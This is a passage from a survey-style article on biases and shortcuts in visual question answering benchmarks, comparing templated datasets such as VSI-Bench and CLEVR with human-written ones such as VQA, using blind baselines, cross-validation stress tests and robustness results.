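| Order of appearance | Notes when each object first fills enough of the frame | Some objects tend to come early, others late |

The counting pattern arises partly because Yang and colleagues left out objects that occur only once, which would have made trivial questions. In an ordinary room, the next most likely number is two. According to *ReVSI*, "2" is the right answer to 53% of the counting questions, and always answering "2" scores 62%. The score is nine points higher because VSI-Bench gives partial credit for near misses, so "2" earns 40% of a mark when the answer is 3.

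Yang and colleagues had people review the questions repeatedly. They also tested six strong models without the video, and these generally scored lower than they would have by always giving each task's most common answer. Yang and colleagues concluded that the video was essential. But there were hints that some questions could be answered without it. The blind models did well on object size, and one, LongVILA-8B, scored 47.5% on counting because it often answered "2".

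*Cambrian-1* (2024) introduced CV-Bench, a benchmark of 2,638 questions. A program built the questions from the labels of existing image collections, and people inspected each one. The questions cover counting, the relative position of objects, and which of two objects is closer. Brown and colleagues found that in the depth questions, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 cases where they appear, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of its 42. An inspector who checks one question at a time can't notice this, because each answer is correct.

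### The Test-set Stress-Test

Brown and colleagues argue that a blind test of an existing model reveals what they call knowledge-based shortcuts, because the model already has the general knowledge. But the test can miss statistical shortcuts, such as the frequency of the answer "2". A model that has never encountered the benchmark has not learned how often the answer is "2", so it may fail the questions blind even though a little training on the benchmark would let it pass.

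Their Test-set Stress-Test measures the effect of that practice with k-fold cross-validation, a standard statistical method. For VSI-Bench, it goes as follows:

1. Divide the 5,130 questions at random into five parts of 1,026.
2. Fine-tune a language model on the text and answers of four parts, with no video.
3. Test it on the remaining part.
4. Repeat until each part has been the test once.

Every question gets a score from a model that did not train on it. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability that the model assigns to the right option. The difference between the average of these scores and the same model's score before fine-tuning estimates how much the benchmark's own patterns help the model answer. Brown and colleagues used Qwen2-7B, a small open model, and the procedure took 36 minutes on one graphics processor.

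The test covered five benchmarks. VSI-Bench and CV-Bench use templates. VideoMME is a general test of video understanding, and MMMU has questions from many academic disciplines. MMStar served as a control, since its makers had already used blind language models to remove questions that don't need the image. The last column gives the blind accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on multiple-choice questions, and uses a different scoring rule from the other columns.

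| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B before training | Qwen2-7B after training | Change in points | GPT-4o without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, all questions | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | – |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5 | 39.1 | +13.6 | 34.0 |
| VSI-Bench, numerical | 24.0 | 46.0 | +21.9 | – |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |
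| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | – |

Before training, blind scores on MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench are both close to 25%, and the two benchmarks appear equally resistant to shortcuts. After training, the scores are almost ten points apart, so the ordinary blind test did not reveal most of VSI-Bench's weakness.

Training on MMMU's questions barely helped Qwen2-7B, but GPT-4o answered more than half of them correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's score to general knowledge. When they tested three sizes of one model family, blind scores rose with size on MMMU but stayed flat on VSI-Bench. A benchmark without templates can therefore be easier to answer blind than a templated one, even if its questions have few patterns to learn.

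The exact figures depend on the method. The change on MMMU is −0.7 when measured by probability but +5.4 when measured by plain accuracy. The change on CV-Bench varied between about 13 and 18 points when Brown and colleagues repeated the test. The VSI-Bench result is steadier. The change was still 17.0 points when all questions about a room stayed in the same part, either training or test, so having the same rooms in both parts can't fully explain it.

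It is harder to say how much of the contrast between benchmarks is due to templates, because only two of the five use them, and both of those cover spatial topics and concentrate on a few kinds of question. VSI-Bench has 565 questions about how many of some object a room contains, and the answer to more than half of them would be "2" however they were worded. MMMU spreads fewer questions over many more subjects. Its 847 multiple-choice questions leave about 680 for training in each round, compared with about 4,100 for VSI-Bench, so there were fewer examples to learn from as well as fewer patterns to learn. A cleaner experiment would keep the rooms and answers the same and change only the wording.

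### Ten thousand practice questions

The Test-set Stress-Test trains on a benchmark's real answers, which a model under evaluation should never see. The patterns are still a problem because training questions from the same generator contain them too. Brown and colleagues showed this by applying VSI-Bench's templates to other rooms from the same three collections and fine-tuning a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 of the resulting questions. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 without it.

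They also tested the model on VSI-Bench-Debiased, a reduced version of the benchmark that they made with hand-written filters for each type of question. The filters removed, for example, objects whose size was close to the average for their category.

| Test set | Model | With video | Without video | Vision-blind gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | Before fine-tuning | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| VSI-Bench | After fine-tuning | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
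| VSI-Bench-Debiased | Before fine-tuning | 31.3 | 20.3 | 11.0 |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | After fine-tuning | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

The fine-tuned model's vision-blind gap is 57.1 − 44.7 = 12.4 points on the original benchmark and 48.7 − 32.0 = 16.7 points on the debiased version. The filters removed 2,768 questions, or 54%. To check whether the smaller size alone widened the gap, Brown and colleagues removed 54% of the original questions at random in ten separate trials. The gap stayed at 12.4 points on average, so the widening depended on which questions the filters removed.

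For Cambrian-S, another model with a lot of spatial training, the gap grew from 19.2 to 26.0 points, but for five models without the extra training, it changed by between −0.5 and +2.2 points. One would expect this difference if the filters mainly remove patterns that a model has to learn from similar questions.

The filters also left some shortcuts in place. On the debiased version, fine-tuning still raised the score without video by 11.7 points, about two-thirds of the 17.4 points gained with video. The filters may have added a bias as well, because a test without beds of average length will penalise a model for expecting a bed to be of average length.

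A similar rise in both scores doesn't prove that the model with video used the shortcuts. It might have learned to measure objects properly instead. *ReVSI* provides more direct evidence from 997 counting questions about videos edited to remove every frame that shows the object, so the right answer is always zero. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model, got 55.8% right, and VST-7B-SFT, a version of it fine-tuned on spatial questions, got 1.1%. With entirely black videos, the scores were 99.8% and 0.4%. The fine-tuned model had evidently learned to answer "How many" questions with a positive number, whatever the video shows. It may never have been trained on a question whose answer was zero, as VSI-Bench's rules don't produce one, but the absence of zeros would be another regularity of the question generator.

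Some gains from fine-tuning carried over to *ReVSI*'s corrected and more varied questions. On *ReVSI*, VST-7B-SFT scored 37.6 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on distances and 18.2 points higher on object sizes. On counting, it scored 35.2 points higher on VSI-Bench but 1.5 points lower on *ReVSI*. Differences between the two benchmarks reflect both *ReVSI*'s more varied questions and its correction of many wrong labels.

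*Beyond 3D VQAs* (Yeh, Qian and colleagues, 2026) put VSI-Bench's average object and room sizes into the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, a 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.47 to 0.64 on object size, from 0.24 to 0.38 on room size, and from 0.14 to 0.61 on the distance between objects. The distance score exceeded the 0.49 of a model fine-tuned for spatial questions. This result is puzzling, because the size of a sofa reveals little about how far it is from the door, and always giving the most common distance scores only 0.32. The averages also came from the test's own answers, so the experiment shows how much these statistics can raise scores, but a model would not have them in an ordinary evaluation.

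Several developers have since used VSI-Bench-Debiased to defend their results. *SIMS-V* (2025), which trains models on questions about simulated rooms, reports gains of 7.7 and 5.4 points on it for two models. In *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026), two models score 56.4 and 57.0 on it, each 6.3 points lower than on the original. *SpatialDuet* (2026) leads an earlier model by about 7 points on VSI-Bench and by a similar margin on the debiased questions. These results make it unlikely that the improvements come only from exploiting the patterns that the filters removed. The models may still exploit the remaining patterns, which were enough to raise a blind model's score from 20.3 to 32.0, so the results would be more convincing with a blind score beside each one.

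### Whether the shortcuts are easy to find and remove

Defenders of templates can argue that such biases are at least systematic, so researchers can trace a shortcut to a particular template or sampling rule and change it. Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge that GQA's generated questions have a limited vocabulary and artificial grammar, but consider the control over the data worth it. The evidence that these shortcuts can be fixed is stronger than the evidence that they are easy to find.

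Shortcuts can be quick to find. Brown and colleagues made a second version of their test with a random forest, a simple statistical model that trains in seconds and shows which clues it uses. On VSI-Bench's object-size questions it scored 61.4%, compared with 29.9% for always giving the most common answer, and it relied almost entirely on the average size of each category. A designer could therefore drop dishwashers, which are nearly all about 90 cm, and keep ceiling lights, which vary a great deal. The same approach did not work on MMMU, where removing the 100 questions that the language model's training had helped with most changed another model's vision-blind gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range for random removal.

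But the two versions of the test selected largely different questions for removal from VSI-Bench. The sets had 68 questions in common out of 1,132, although the methods also ranked questions differently. VSI-Bench had already gone through several rounds of human review and a blind test before anyone ran either version.

Sun, Rajaraman and colleagues (2026), in *ReSTI*, show how easily a repair can introduce a new shortcut. They audited STI-Bench, a video benchmark whose answers are computed from recorded positions and movements, with five options per question. On 1,129 numerical questions, always picking the middle value scored 46.9%, where chance is 20%. In an early revision of the questions about how far a camera had turned, they placed the four decoys 7.5 and 15 degrees to either side of the true angle. If the answer was 40 degrees, the options were 25, 32.5, 40, 47.5 and 55. Picking the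 middle value then solved 179 of the 185 questions. In another task, the options produced by their first generator revealed the answer to all 314 questions.

Sun and colleagues caught both mistakes by testing the options without the video or the question. Options can also help a model that has the question but no picture. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compares typing a number with choosing among five candidates, and finds that offering candidates can greatly improve scores on counting blocks even when no blocks are shown.

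A test on options alone is less informative if the model can decline to guess. *CausalSpatial* (2026) reports that removing the image lowered accuracy from 45–52% to 9–35%. With only the options, models chose "Not Sure" 65–97% of the time. These results are good evidence against shortcuts the models already knew, but when a model declines to guess, the test can't show what it could learn from the answers to other questions.

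Templates have a clearer advantage when a benchmark needs repair. Sun and colleagues kept all 185 camera questions and their correct answers but generated new options with irregular spacing. The accuracy of always picking the middle value fell from 96.8% to 20.0%. Removing more than half of VSI-Bench was a much cruder repair, and it also changed what the benchmark tests, because the filters took out 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones.

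*ReVSI* instead changes how the questions are generated. It brings back objects that occur only once, adds questions about the combined number of two kinds of object, drops beds and toilets from the size questions, and excludes distances under a metre. These changes required new manual annotations for 381 scenes. Always giving the most common answer now scores 52.2% on counting, down from 62.1%, and 17.4% on object size, down from 29.9%. But on distances, its score rose from 32.0% to 40.1%. Partial credit depends on the error relative to the true distance, so with the shortest distances removed, a single mid-range guess probably earns some credit on more of the questions.

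## How much reasoning a templated question tests, and whether it carries over

Balancing makes it harder to guess an answer without the picture, but a model that has the picture may not need to carry out every step in the question. CLEVR's questions can run to more than 40 words and refer to four objects in turn, yet on many images a much simpler search finds the same answer.

### Long questions with short solutions

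Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the shape of a large object. The object is to the left of a large blue cylinder, which is in front of a rubber cylinder, which is to the right of a purple metal thing. The scene contains two blue cylinders and two rubber ones, so identifying the object requires following the whole description. But every large object to the left of a cylinder in this scene is itself a cylinder, so a model can start from the wrong cylinder and still give the right answer.

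Johnson and colleagues define a question's size as the number of functions in its program. Its effective size is the number of functions in the shortest program that gives the same answer on that image, which they find by removing functions and running what remains on the scene graph. In the example, this leaves "What shape is a large object left of a cylinder?" The full question takes 17 of CLEVR's functions and the short one about seven. The short question would normally be ill-posed because the scene has several cylinders, so they relax the rules for running it.

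Effective size depends on the picture as well as the question. If the picture also had a large sphere to the left of one of the other cylinders, the short version would no longer be enough to determine the answer. A longer template therefore doesn't guarantee harder questions.

On questions about an object's attributes, accuracy had no visible relation to actual size, but every network made more mistakes as effective size grew. Effective size is still a rough measure of reasoning, because it counts picking out the red things and finding everything behind an object as one operation each, although the second is probably harder.

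A model can also answer some spatial questions from absolute position, because an object to the right of another is often on the right side of the picture. Johnson and colleagues checked for this by changing `relate` so that it ignores the object it starts from and returns everything in the matching half of the image. If the program's answer stays the same, the question needs only absolute position. One such question is "What size is the cube right of the red sphere?", from the five-object scene used earlier to explain CLEVR's generator. If that picture is nine units wide, only the small cube lies in its right half, so a model can ignore the sphere.

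The best network in the 2016 tests used attention, a mechanism that learns which parts of an image to focus on. Without the absolute-position questions, it did significantly worse on attribute questions. On the remaining counting questions, no network given the image beat the LSTM given only the question, and on the remaining existence questions, none beat always giving the most common answer. Johnson and colleagues concluded that the networks had not learned what the spatial words mean.

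### New combinations and longer programs

A network might also memorise which colours go with which shapes. To test this, Johnson and colleagues made the Compositional Generalization Test, or CoGenT, which has two versions of CLEVR. In Condition A, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In Condition B, cubes and cylinders swap colours. Spheres can have any of the eight colours in both conditions. The researchers trained the networks on Condition A and tested them on both.

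| Question to the attention network | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of spheres | 83.8% | 83.5% |
| Colour of cubes and cylinders | 85.2% | 51.1% |
| Material of spheres | 91.7% | 90.4% |
| Material of cubes and cylinders | 90.0% | 80.8% |

The network could still name the colours of spheres, but it lost 34 points when cubes and cylinders appeared in colours they had not had in training. Part of the drop came from a language prior. On the same questions, the LSTM without the image fell from 20.2% to 7.4%, probably because it had learned four likely colours for each shape and all four were now wrong.

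More accurate networks had the same weakness. Johnson and colleagues later built a model in which a program generator turns the question into a functional program and an execution engine runs the program on the picture, with a small neural network for each function. After training with the correct programs for 18,000 questions, it scored 95.4% on CLEVR, compared with 92.6% for people. *FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017) reached 97.7% with a more general network, in which the question adjusts how strongly each feature of the image counts.

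On CoGenT, the program-based model fell from 96.6% in Condition A to 73.7% in Condition B, and FiLM fell from 98.3% to 75.6%. These figures cover all questions, so they are not directly comparable with the colour scores in the table. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of multimodal tests, describes the same kind of drop in many models that had scored near the ceiling on standard CLEVR.

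Johnson and colleagues suggest that a model that never sees a red cube has no reason to learn that "red" refers to a colour and not a shape. This can't be the whole explanation, since Condition A contains red spheres. Further training on 30,000 questions from Condition B raised the program-based model's accuracy on that condition to 92.7% but lowered its accuracy on Condition A to 76.1%, apparently because the model learned the new combinations and lost some of the old ones. Johnson and colleagues expect that training on both conditions together would reduce the problem.

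The same model also had trouble with programs longer than those it was trained on. Johnson and colleagues counted a question family as short if its programs averaged fewer than 16 functions. After training on short questions alone, the model scored 95.9% on short questions and 55.3% on long ones. On the long questions, it lost most of its advantage over a network given only the question text, which scored 48.6%. A version of the attention network scored 64.3% on long questions, although it was far less accurate than the model on short ones.

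One of the model's mistakes helps explain the drop. The question compared the number of matte blocks in front of a yellow cylinder with the number of red rubber spheres to the left of a large red cylinder. The model's program compared the number of blocks with the number of large red cylinders. It included the right objects but stopped early, using 15 functions instead of the correct 20.

Johnson and colleagues then trained the program generator further on questions of all lengths, without giving it any of the correct long programs. They left the execution engine, which examines the picture, unchanged. Accuracy on long questions rose to 77.8%, so at least 22 points of the loss came from how the model read the questions.

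### The same scenes in people's own words

CLEVR-Humans keeps CLEVR's images and possible answers but replaces the questions. Johnson and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work site, some CLEVR questions as examples and asked them to write questions that a smart robot would find hard. Three workers answered each new question, and the researchers removed those that most of the three got wrong. This left 17,817 questions for training, 7,202 for validation and 7,145 for testing, with one question per image.

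The next table compares models trained on CLEVR. The last column gives their scores after further training on the human questions.

| Model | CLEVR | CLEVR-Humans | CLEVR-Humans after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without the image | 47.0% | 27.5% | 36.5% |
| LSTM with the image | 54.3% | 37.7% | 43.2% |
| Attention network | 73.2% | 50.4% | 57.6% |
| Program-based model | 95.4% | 54.0% | 66.6% |
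| FiLM | 97.7% | 56.6% | 75.9% |

The program-based model scored 22 points higher than the attention network on CLEVR, but less than 4 points higher on questions written by people. Someone using the CLEVR scores to choose between the two for human questions would have overestimated the difference. FiLM and the program-based model scored nearly the same on CLEVR, but after further training FiLM scored 9 points higher on the human questions.

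The LSTM without the image lost almost 20 points, so some of the clues it had learned from CLEVR's wording no longer worked. It gained 9 points from further training. Some of the program-based model's 12.6-point gain may therefore have come from learning which answers are common in the human questions rather than from understanding them better.

The simplest cause of the drop is vocabulary. People used words that never appear in CLEVR's templates, such as "box", and the program-based model started with random values for these words. Further training changed only its program generator, which learned to connect "box" with a function it already had.

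People also use some of CLEVR's words differently than CLEVR does. A model that correctly applies CLEVR's geometric definition of "left" can still give an answer that the person who wrote the question would reject.

Other questions need skills that CLEVR's list of functions lacks. To answer "What color is the object with a unique shape?", a program would have to go through the shapes and count the objects with each one. According to Perez and colleagues, FiLM could handle reflections and partly hidden objects after further training, but it still struggled with a question about which shape would be most common if all the cubes disappeared. Another of their examples, "What object is the color of grass?", requires a little general knowledge, although Johnson and colleagues describe CLEVR-Humans as free of questions that need common sense.

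Neither paper measured how much each cause contributed. *NePTune* (Kamali and Kordjamshidi, 2025) provides some evidence by changing one part of a program-based system at a time. The original system recognised colours, shapes and relations with components trained on CLEVR, and scored 56.12% on CLEVR-Humans. Replacing those components with a general vision-language model (which takes images and text and replies in text) raised the score to 68.48%. Also letting the programs use ordinary Python, including loops and conditions, raised it to 87.67%.

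The larger gain came from the second change, which suggests that the fixed list of functions was a serious obstacle. But part of the gain must have come from Python making the programs more reliable. When a language model wrote programs in the special notations of two older systems, only 64% and 70% of them ran without an error, compared with 97% for NePTune's Python.

### General models on the old questions

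Kamali and Kordjamshidi also tested general vision-language models without any further training on CLEVR. Their results look very different from those of two specialised systems, NeSyCoCo and LEFT, which had trained on it:

| System | Trained for CLEVR | CLEVR | CLEVR-Humans | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeSyCoCo | Yes | 99.68% | 56.12% | 43.6 |
| LEFT | Yes | 99.50% | 56.69% | 42.8 |
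| Qwen2-VL-7B | No | 93.55% | 84.12% | 9.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | No | 90.25% | 85.95% | 4.3 |
| Ovis1.6-9B | No | 85.00% | 79.96% | 5.0 |

The systems that were most accurate on CLEVR were the least accurate on the human questions. General models have learned from a wide range of human text, so it makes sense that they have less trouble with people's wording. But CLEVR has been public since 2016, and Kamali and Kordjamshidi caution that the models' training data may have included popular benchmarks.

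The question types on which networks do poorly have also changed since 2016. The attention network's figures are given as ranges for question types where Johnson and colleagues reported several subtypes.

| Question type | Attention network, 2016 | InternVL2.5-8B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute of one object | 81–88% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Comparing two objects' attributes | About 50% | 98.6% | 96.0% |
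| Comparing two numbers | 60–82% | 90.9% | 86.5% |
| Existence | 71.1% | 87.1% | 96.6% |
| Counting | 52.2% | 74.6% | 86.7% |

Models once did no better than chance on questions that compare two objects' attributes, but InternVL2.5 answers almost all of them correctly. Counting remains its weakest category, where it scores 12 points below people.

High scores on CLEVR's questions did not carry over to other tasks in the same rendered world. The three general models found the object that a phrase described between 4% and 27% of the time. They scored 43–52% on visual puzzles and 47–53% on pattern-completion problems. InternVL2.5's score on finding objects rose from 27% to 91% when NePTune's programs broke the task into simple checks. The model could evidently recognise the colours and shapes but had trouble combining them in this task. The form of the answer may have caused some of the trouble,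 because the model had to mark a location instead of naming a colour or a number.

### Changing only the words

The people who wrote questions for CLEVR-Humans could change what they asked as well as how they asked it. To isolate the effect of wording, a researcher has to rephrase the same question and keep its image and answer. *When to Trust the Answer* (2025) does this for 35 templated questions about surgical images, such as "Where is clip applier located?" It argues that templated benchmarks can overstate a model's robustness, because surgeons express the same request in many ways and a model may have learned only the familiar sentences.

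Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, had a language model write ten new wordings of each question. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "yes" to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" and "no" to "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?" They tested the model on the 7,600 items of NaturalBench, where each question comes with two photographs that need different answers. The model gave the same answer to every wording for 67% of the items.

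The model's accuracy on these stable items was 85%, compared with 78.7% overall, which implies about 66% on the rest. Rewording therefore tends to affect questions the model was already more likely to get wrong. A language model wrote the rewordings, so a few may have changed the question's meaning. Shifting the image sideways by at most 16 pixels also changed the answer at least once for 17% of images.

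Milder rewordings have smaller effects. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) compares eight ways of asking for an object's colour, all close to "What color is the {object}?" On average, results matched those for the plain wording 93.9% of the time, and all eight wordings gave the same result in 81.7% of samples. But when the researchers reversed a question about size to "Which is smaller?", agreement was between 48% and 54%, which is near chance. They interpret this as a sign that the models matched keywords without comparing the objects.

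Average accuracy can hide how sensitive a system is to a question's wording. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports that paraphrasing questions changed 8–23% of the answers given by four systems for reading pathology slides, but had no detectable effect on their accuracy. New mistakes must have roughly cancelled out new correct answers.

Another kind of rewording also changes the form of the answer. *Tinted Frames* (2026) takes GQA questions that a model has answered correctly in open form and turns each into a yes/no question and a multiple-choice question. Three models, Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.1V, got at least one of the new versions wrong for more than 15% of these questions. Models still often give inconsistent answers, as MAC did on GQA's entailed questions in 2019.

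Benchmark designers could easily measure this instability with a template engine. If CLEVR's generator produced every wording of a question for the same picture, instead of one, they could report how often a model's answer stayed the same.

### Changing only the picture

A templated score may also fail to carry over because the pictures are unrealistic. Kamali and Kordjamshidi compared rendered scenes from CLEVR with photographs from Visual Genome, using scene graphs from each to generate the same style of simple yes/no question, such as "Is the object in the bounding box a bird?" They scored the models with F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed and false positives. InternVL2.5 scored 94.5 on the rendered scenes and 90.4 on the photographs, while Qwen2-VL-7B scored 86.6 and 90.8. Neither kind of picture was consistently harder, although the two sets of questions were about different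 objects.

*Lost in Reality* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a picture's presentation changes but its content stays the same. Its benchmark, RealForm, uses charts, diagrams and mathematical figures from six existing benchmarks. Most benchmarks supply a clean digital copy of such a figure, whereas a student might photograph it on a worksheet.

They made the realistic versions as follows:

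1. An image generator draws an empty surface, such as a sheet of paper, a monitor or a projected slide.
2. A program warps the original figure onto the surface, so that every label and number stays the same.
3. The program adds effects such as blur, stains and rotation.
4. Two vision-language models check the results and remove unreadable images and upright ones that are as easy to read as the original.

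The model always receives the question as ordinary text. Fan and colleagues also replaced questions that a text-only model could answer. The finished set has 1,580 questions and 4,551 realistic images on 15 kinds of surface. They define a model's form gap as its loss of accuracy compared with the clean figures.

All 23 open models tested, which had between 2 billion and 397 billion parameters, lost 7.6 to 15.0 points of accuracy, with an average loss of about 12. The largest open model still lost 10.6. The three strongest closed models lost only 1.6 to 4.4 points, but another closed model, GPT-6-Luna, lost 14.6.

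Because the checkers removed images that were too easy to read, the realistic set might be harder than ordinary photographs. To test this, Fan and colleagues photographed figures from 120 of the questions on real screens and paper. The open models lost an average of 12.4 points on these photographs and 11.7 on the artificial images for the same questions, so the artificial images are a good substitute, at least on average. In a manual check, 96% of sampled images were readable, so a few unreadable images could explain part of the strongest models' small losses.

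Rotation and small text were particularly difficult. Qwen3-VL-4B lost 21.8 points on images stored sideways or upside down and 7.3 on upright ones. It lost 19.1 points when the text was less than 15 pixels high and 8.9 when it was at least 25. Every open model lost 4.6 to 9.1 points on upright images, so rotation was not the only cause.

RealForm's results show that a model's accuracy can fall even when the wording of the questions does not change. A designer who replaced templates with human-written questions but kept clean images would not discover this weakness. RealForm leaves out natural photographs, so its results do not show how well a CLEVR score would carry over to them.

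### Templates for finding specific faults

Johnson and colleagues wrote in 2016 that accuracy on CLEVR was not "an end goal in itself". They thought a hand-made system with built-in knowledge of CLEVR's world might do well there and fail elsewhere, so they recommended using other datasets alongside CLEVR. The later results of NeSyCoCo and LEFT fit this warning, although both systems learned from data.

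CLEVR was designed mainly to locate faults in models. For example, the attention network scored 93% on questions that link objects by position but 78% on questions that link them by a shared attribute, such as "What color is the cube that is the same size as the sphere?" It also scored 92% on questions whose two spatial relations formed a chain, but only 74% on those that required it to follow two separate branches and combine the results. Johnson and colleagues suspected that the network had no good way to keep one intermediate result while finding another, which they could not have inferred from its overall accuracy of 68.5%.

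Researchers still generate new templated questions for such purposes. *CVT-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can work out where objects would be from another viewpoint. It has 5,703 questions about 100 scenes made with CLEVR's rendering software, and 6,130 questions that follow the same rules about 100 real indoor scenes. The models can identify the labelled objects in the rendered scenes, so their wrong answers about viewpoint there are unlikely to come from failing to recognise the objects.

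*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tests for a subtler version of the absolute-position shortcut, in which models may judge relations from the flat picture instead of the three-dimensional scene. It contains rendered scenes like CLEVR's and true/false statements about five relations: whether one object is closer than another, whether it is taller, whether two objects touch, whether one is between two others, and whether an object would fit through a gap.

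In one scene, a pink cube is nearer to the camera than the gap between a purple cylinder and an orange sphere. The cube is 132 pixels wide in the picture and the gap is 60, but on the ground the cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap is 1.85, so the cube would fit. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered incorrectly from the picture but correctly from an overhead map of the scene.

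For each statement, a program calculates the true answer and the answer that a simple reading of the picture, which treats the scene as flat, would give. It then selects statements so that the simple reading is right exactly half the time. Without this balancing, a model could nearly pass the test using the simple reading alone, because with objects placed at random, that reading was right for 82–99% of possible statements about four of the relations. Dan defines the shortcut gap as a model's accuracy when the simple reading is right minus its accuracy when that reading is wrong.

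The results below are for the middle of three difficulty levels, with the models set to low reasoning effort.

| Model | Accuracy from the picture | Shortcut gap in points | Gap without "between" and "touching" | Accuracy from coordinates and definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.7% | 21.3 | 11.7 | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.5% | 35.0 | 27.2 | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 81.7% | 24.7 | 20.6 | 99.5% |

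The fourth column leaves out two relations because their misleading cases were unusually difficult in other ways. For "touching", another object always hid the point of contact. Claude Opus 5.5's remaining gap came mostly from judging whether objects fit through openings. With high reasoning effort, its gap on that relation fell from 32 points to 10. GPT-5.5's accuracy on the misleading statements about fitting rose from 33% to 57%.

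In the last column, the models received the objects' positions on the ground as text, without the picture, along with an exact definition of each relation. They scored nearly perfectly, so they could reason about the relations but made mistakes when working out the layout from the picture. Five other models, including Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-VL-235B, never exceeded 68% even with the coordinates, so better vision alone would not have been enough for them.

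Dan also checked whether the fault appears in photographs, using questions from CV-Bench. When two objects stand on the same floor, the one lower in the picture is usually nearer the camera. The three leading models were 10 to 22 points less accurate on photographs where this rule gave the wrong answer than on those where it gave the right one.

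## How people write questions, and the shortcuts they leave

People vary their wording far more than a template engine does, but they still have habits in what they ask. A model can learn these habits and use them to answer questions without the picture.

### Questions to stump a robot

Agrawal and colleagues used 204,721 photographs from COCO for their 2015 free-text dataset. COCO's makers had looked for scenes with several objects in their usual surroundings, and Agrawal's team expected these to prompt more varied questions. Three crowd workers each wrote one question about each photograph, and they could see any questions already written about it.

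In pilot studies, the researchers asked workers for questions that would be difficult for a toddler, an alien or a "smart robot". The robot version produced the most interesting and varied questions. The final instructions described a robot that could name and locate every object in a picture, and could recognise scenes, facial expressions and properties such as colour. Workers had to ask a question that this robot probably couldn't answer but that anyone looking at the picture easily could. They were also told to ask only questions that required the picture.

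Some of the questions people wrote would be very hard to produce with templates. "Are these boats too tall to fit under the bridge?" requires a comparison that few annotators would have thought to label, and "What government document is needed to partake in this activity?" requires knowledge about the world. Ten workers judged each question in a sample of 10,000 on whether answering it took common sense. At least three of the ten thought it did for 47% of the questions, and at least six thought so for 18%.

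Many workers seem to have forgotten about the robot, though. About 9% of the questions begin with "what color", although the instructions said the robot could recognise colours, and another 10% begin with "how many". Most questions are only four to ten words long. In a related study, workers thought a child of eight or younger could answer 55% of them. About 38% of the answers are "yes" or "no", and 89% are a single word.

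### Why people's questions are easy to guess

The workers looked at the photographs while they wrote, so they mostly asked about things that were there. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) call this visual priming bias in *Making the V in VQA Matter*. Hardly anyone asks "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" about a picture without one, and the answer to questions that begin "Is there a clock" is "yes" 98% of the time. For questions that begin "Do you see a", a model can score 87% by always answering "yes" without reading the rest of the question. A template engine can avoid this problem by asking about absent objects on purpose, as CLEVR's does.

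The bias sometimes favours "no". The answer to questions that begin "Is the man standing" is "no" 69% of the time, perhaps because people think to ask this when the man is sitting down.

People also ask about common objects, and COCO's photographs contain some objects and activities far more often than others. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) note in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that a surprising number of the photographs show people surfing or playing with a Wii games console. "Tennis" correctly answers 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" correctly answers 39% of those that begin "How many".

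Agrawal and colleagues measured how far such patterns go by giving people and neural networks the questions without the photographs:

| Kind of answer | People, question only | LSTM, question only | LSTM with the image | People with the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 67.6% | 78.4% | 80.5% | 95.8% |
| Number | 25.8% | 34.7% | 36.8% | 83.4% |
| Other | 21.2% | 30.0% | 43.1% | 72.7% |
| All questions | 40.8% | 50.39% | 57.75% | 83.3% |

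Adding the image raised the network's score by only 7.4 points. Scores on yes/no and counting questions rose by about two points each, and most of the gain came from questions with other answers, such as objects and colours. When neither saw the image, the network beat people by almost ten points, much as another network had on DAQUAR.

### DAQUAR and COCO-QA

A small gain from the image can also mean that a network is poor at interpreting images. Ren and colleagues trained the same kinds of model on the human-written questions in the 37-object-class version of DAQUAR and on COCO-QA's questions, which a program generated from captions.

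| Method | DAQUAR | COCO-QA |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for the type of question | 18.2% | 7.3% |
| Words of the question, no image | 32.7% | 37.5% |
| Words of the question and the image | 34.2% | 55.9% |
| Average of three models with the image | 36.9% | 57.8% |

When the simple word-based model also received the image, its score rose by 1.5 points on DAQUAR and 18.4 on COCO-QA. Its score without the image was also lower on DAQUAR, so the smaller gain there does not show that human-written questions are easier to answer blind. The two benchmarks differed more in how much the image helped than in blind score.

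Ren and colleagues offer three explanations, none about who wrote the questions. The part of the model that processes images had been trained on photographs more like COCO's than like DAQUAR's indoor scenes. COCO's pictures also contain fewer objects than DAQUAR's cluttered rooms, and COCO-QA has far more training questions. The earlier test on people showed that DAQUAR's questions do require the picture.

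### Two pictures for every question

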